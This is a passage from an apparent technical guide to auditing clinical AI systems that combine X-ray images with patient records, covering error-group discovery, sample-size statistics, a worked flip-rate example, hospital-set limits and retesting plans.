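The first term is the group's share of all cases, and the others measure how typical the case is of the group. A larger γ gives more weight to the labels and predictions, so cases with the same kind of error tend to fall in the same group. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit set γ to 10.

They tested the method on chest X-ray classifiers deliberately trained to have one of three faults, with 100 classifiers for each fault. The first set had learned a false link between medical devices, such as tubes, and the absence of pneumothorax. The second had seen very few side views of enlarged hearts, and the third had trained on front views with 30% of the positive labels reversed. The score is the share of the ten most typical cases in the discovered group that had the feature behind the fault.

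| Data used for the search | False link | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, without grouping | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and header data | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and header data | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Header data only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and header data | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |

Grouping clearly helped with the first two faults. Header data did very well on the rare view because the header records the view. Adding more data sources did not always help. When the labels were wrong, using all three sources was worse than using the image alone, and a search based on header data alone found no valid group in more than half of the runs.

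These scores are probably optimistic. The method could return up to five groups, and the researchers reported the highest-scoring one. An auditor who doesn't already know the fault can't do that. The researchers also made the failing group 20% of every test set. The dependence on known faults is hard to avoid because most public datasets don't identify the groups on which a model fails, as *Domino* (2022), the image-only method they built on, explains.

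A group of images that looks meaningful can still mislead people about where a model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. They then tested each description on other photographs that matched it, and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its usual level for that object. The students were right 73% of the time with groups from Domino, 49% with groups from another method and 35% with randomly chosen errors. How well a description fitted the photographs in a group did not predict whether it was correct.

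The methods look for errors, so they may pick out only the worst examples of a type, as *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) also notes. An auditor should therefore confirm every finding on a new, complete sample of that type. The methods can also miss faults. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the encodings often suppress irregularities in how a machine acquired the image, so clustering can't find the failures those irregularities cause.

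Liu, Bhatia and Fetit audited classifiers that read only the image. To adapt their method to a system that also reads the record, an auditor could count a case as an error when changing the record turned a right answer into a wrong one. The method might then show that these errors are concentrated in, for example, portable X-rays of patients with long problem lists. This adaptation is an untested inference, so any group it finds would need further investigation.

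### How many cases the audit needs

Each comparison should be paired, with the same images tested under both conditions, because this provides more information than using two separate sets of images. The confidence interval should treat the patient as the unit, since several images from one patient are not independent. A patient-level bootstrap does this by resampling whole patients, with all their cases, instead of single images.

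The difference can be large. If patients have m cases each and the results within a patient have a correlation of r, the number of cases has to be divided by

1 + (m − 1) × r

The 3,199 radiographs in *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues) came from 293 patients, or about 11 each. If the correlation between results from the same patient were 0.1, the sample size would have to be divided by 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.1 = 2, making the set equivalent to about 1,600 independent cases. *ModaLens* used a patient-level bootstrap to account for this correlation.

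A test with no failures needs an upper limit too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three for samples above 30. If an event never occurs in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 ÷ n. When a record fault causes no flips in 300 cases that the model got right at baseline, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1%. The exact formula is

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

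where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. It gives 0.99% for 300 cases. With α at 0.01, for 99% confidence, the limit rises to 1.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility for early safety studies.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 60 of the 300 cases are portable X-rays, the limit for those X-rays is 5%. Small test sets therefore can't support strong claims of safety. The median test set in the recent studies Feng reviewed had 150 cases, so even a perfect result would leave a limit of 2%.

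### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests one case from each of 1,200 patients, and the system gets 1,000 of them right. On an identical rerun, 20 of those 1,000 become wrong. After the auditor inserts a fault into the records, 80 of the same 1,000 become wrong. The harmful flip rate is 8%, of which chance accounts for about 2 percentage points and the fault for the other 6.

The interval depends on the cases that flipped in only one of the two runs. Suppose 10 cases flipped in both, so 70 flipped only after the fault and 10 only on the rerun. The standard error of the excess is then

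√(70 + 10 − 60² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0087

which gives a 95% interval of about 4.3 to 7.7 points.

If the fault affects 1% of studies, then out of every 10,000 studies there will be:

10,000 × (1,000 ÷ 1,200) × 0.01 × 0.06 = 5 extra errors

A hospital with 50,000 studies a year would have about 25 extra errors a year, or between 18 and 32 if the only uncertainty is in the flip rate. The fault rate affects this estimate more. With the same excess, a fault that affects 16% of studies would cause 400 extra errors a year, and one that affects 1 in 25,000 would cause one every ten years.

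The calculation counts only right answers that become wrong. Some of the 200 answers that were wrong at baseline may become right after the fault, and the auditor should report these separately because they don't help the patients who were harmed. The calculation also assumes that the fault is equally likely in easy and difficult cases. If long, complicated records contain more faults and produce more flips, the true number of errors will be higher than the calculated number.

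The same arithmetic can set the sample size. If about 8% of baseline-correct cases flip in only one of the two runs, the auditor needs about 770 baseline-correct cases to measure the excess to within 2 percentage points, and about 3,100 to measure it to within 1. If the system is right 83% of the time, the auditor needs about 920 cases in total for 2-point precision.

### Who decides what is acceptable

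The evidence doesn't support a universal pass mark. The number of errors depends on how common the fault is, and the harm depends on the task and how likely a clinician is to catch the mistake. Changing an answer from "normal" to "see a radiologist" mostly wastes time, but the opposite change may leave a cancer untreated.

The hospital using the system should set its own limits before it sees the results. The clinicians responsible for the service should propose them, with the patient safety team and patient representatives involved. The supplier can provide data but has a commercial interest in lenient limits. This division of roles is a judgement about incentives, not an experimental finding.

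A limit on errors can be converted into a limit on flips. If the hospital in the example accepts at most 10 extra errors a year from this fault, the largest acceptable excess is

10 ÷ (50,000 × 0.833 × 0.01) = 2.4%

The upper end of the confidence interval should be below that figure, so that a small test can't pass merely because it is imprecise. The example system, with an excess of 6 points, would fail. The hospital could then reject it, remove the field from the prompt, or reduce the fault rate to 0.3% or less and keep the system as it is. At 0.3%, the largest acceptable excess is 8 points, just above the upper end of the interval (7.7).

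A limit on yearly errors doesn't work for rare and dangerous faults. If 2 wrong-patient records occur a year, even a system that always followed the wrong record would stay below a limit of 10 errors. For such faults, the hospital can require a specific safeguard, such as a check that blocks the output when the patient identifiers on the image and record don't match.

### Silent testing and retests

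After the planted tests, the hospital should run the system silently on its own current cases. This checks details that a prepared dataset can't reproduce, such as whether a laboratory result arrives before the system reads the scan. Published work offers little guidance, since none of the 177 studies in Feng's review evaluated a model prospectively, whether silently or in actual care.

A silent test can also produce paired cases without anyone deliberately introducing an error. When staff correct a record or move a misfiled image to the right patient, the hospital can run the system on both the original and corrected versions. Any differences beyond those seen in the repeat control come from a real local error. There may be few such pairs, and they will include only errors that someone noticed.

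An audit result applies to one model version with one set of inputs. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues changed only the order of the image and the text, and in one version of their test the share of answers that changed after an image swap rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. Restrepo and colleagues found that differently worded requests could also produce different answers. A new record template may therefore matter as much as a new model. No experiment has established how much retesting each change needs, but the following would be a reasonable minimum:

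| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | The complete set of tests |
| New record template or prompt | Baselines, reruns, record changes and image swaps |
| New field | The expected response, then record changes, removal and corruption for that field |
| New laboratory units or test-ordering policy | Removal and corruption tests for the affected fields |
| New scanner or image processing | The image-only baseline and image swaps |

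The hospital should store the test cases, including the exact inputs, so it can rerun them. Bui and colleagues designed their tests for reuse because developers replace models often. Some cases should be new each time, in case the supplier has adjusted the model to the old ones.

A hospital can also use stored cases to detect an update that the supplier did not announce. If the repeat control had a flip rate of 2% and the hospital reruns 300 baseline-correct cases every month, it should expect about 6 flips. If 20 appear, the model or its inputs have probably changed.

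### Whether planted faults predict harm

A flip in a test does not necessarily mean that a patient would be harmed. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes its Source tags as controlled probes, not a simulation of real records. Clinicians will also catch some of the errors, and others won't affect treatment. In the worked example, if clinicians missed 40% of the 25 errors and half of those changed a patient's treatment, 5 patients a year would be affected. Both proportions are invented because no study has measured them for this kind of system.

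Flip rates don't predict how often patients will be harmed, so an audit report shouldn't present them as rates of harm. That isn't a strong reason to skip the tests. If a fault in the records makes a system reverse 8% of its right answers, the hospital knows that safe use depends on keeping that fault out, even if it can't tell how many injuries the fault would cause. Waiting for clinical evidence would mean collecting it from patients exposed to the faults, and the rarest faults might take years to appear. The hospital can make the tests more realistic by copying faults from its own incident reports.

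A good audit result does not prove that a system is safe. The system may have withstood a planted fault because the fault was unrealistic or easy to recognise.

### Too many combinations to test

Another objection is that no hospital can test every possible record. Twenty yes-or-no fields can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, and a real record has more fields, most of them with many possible values. Chiu and colleagues leave simultaneous changes to several fields for future work.

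An auditor can find the most important faults without full coverage. The auditor can start with fields that are often wrong or that could cause severe harm, and can change irrelevant fields all at once. If the answers vary no more than on a rerun with unchanged inputs, the auditor can clear the whole group for those cases, unless the effects of two fields happened to cancel out. If the answers vary more, the auditor splits the group in half and tests each half. If only one of 16 fields is responsible, four rounds of halving will identify it.

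Other fields need testing in pairs because the meaning of one depends on the value of the other. Steroid treatment can raise the white cell count without any infection, for example, so a raised count should change the diagnosis less in a patient who takes steroids. Clinicians can name many such pairs in advance. Auditors can cover the rest with pairwise testing, a method from software engineering that uses a small set of combinations to include every pair of values. Eight combinations are enough for 20 yes-or-no fields. The auditor would run each combination on many images and leave out any that are medically impossible, which may require a few extra combinations to cover the remaining pairs.

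None of the experiments on clinical models used this method, so its success rate is unknown. It can also miss a fault that appears only when three or more fields have particular values. The audit report should list the combinations that nobody tested, and the hospital can use the silent test to see which of them occur in its own records.
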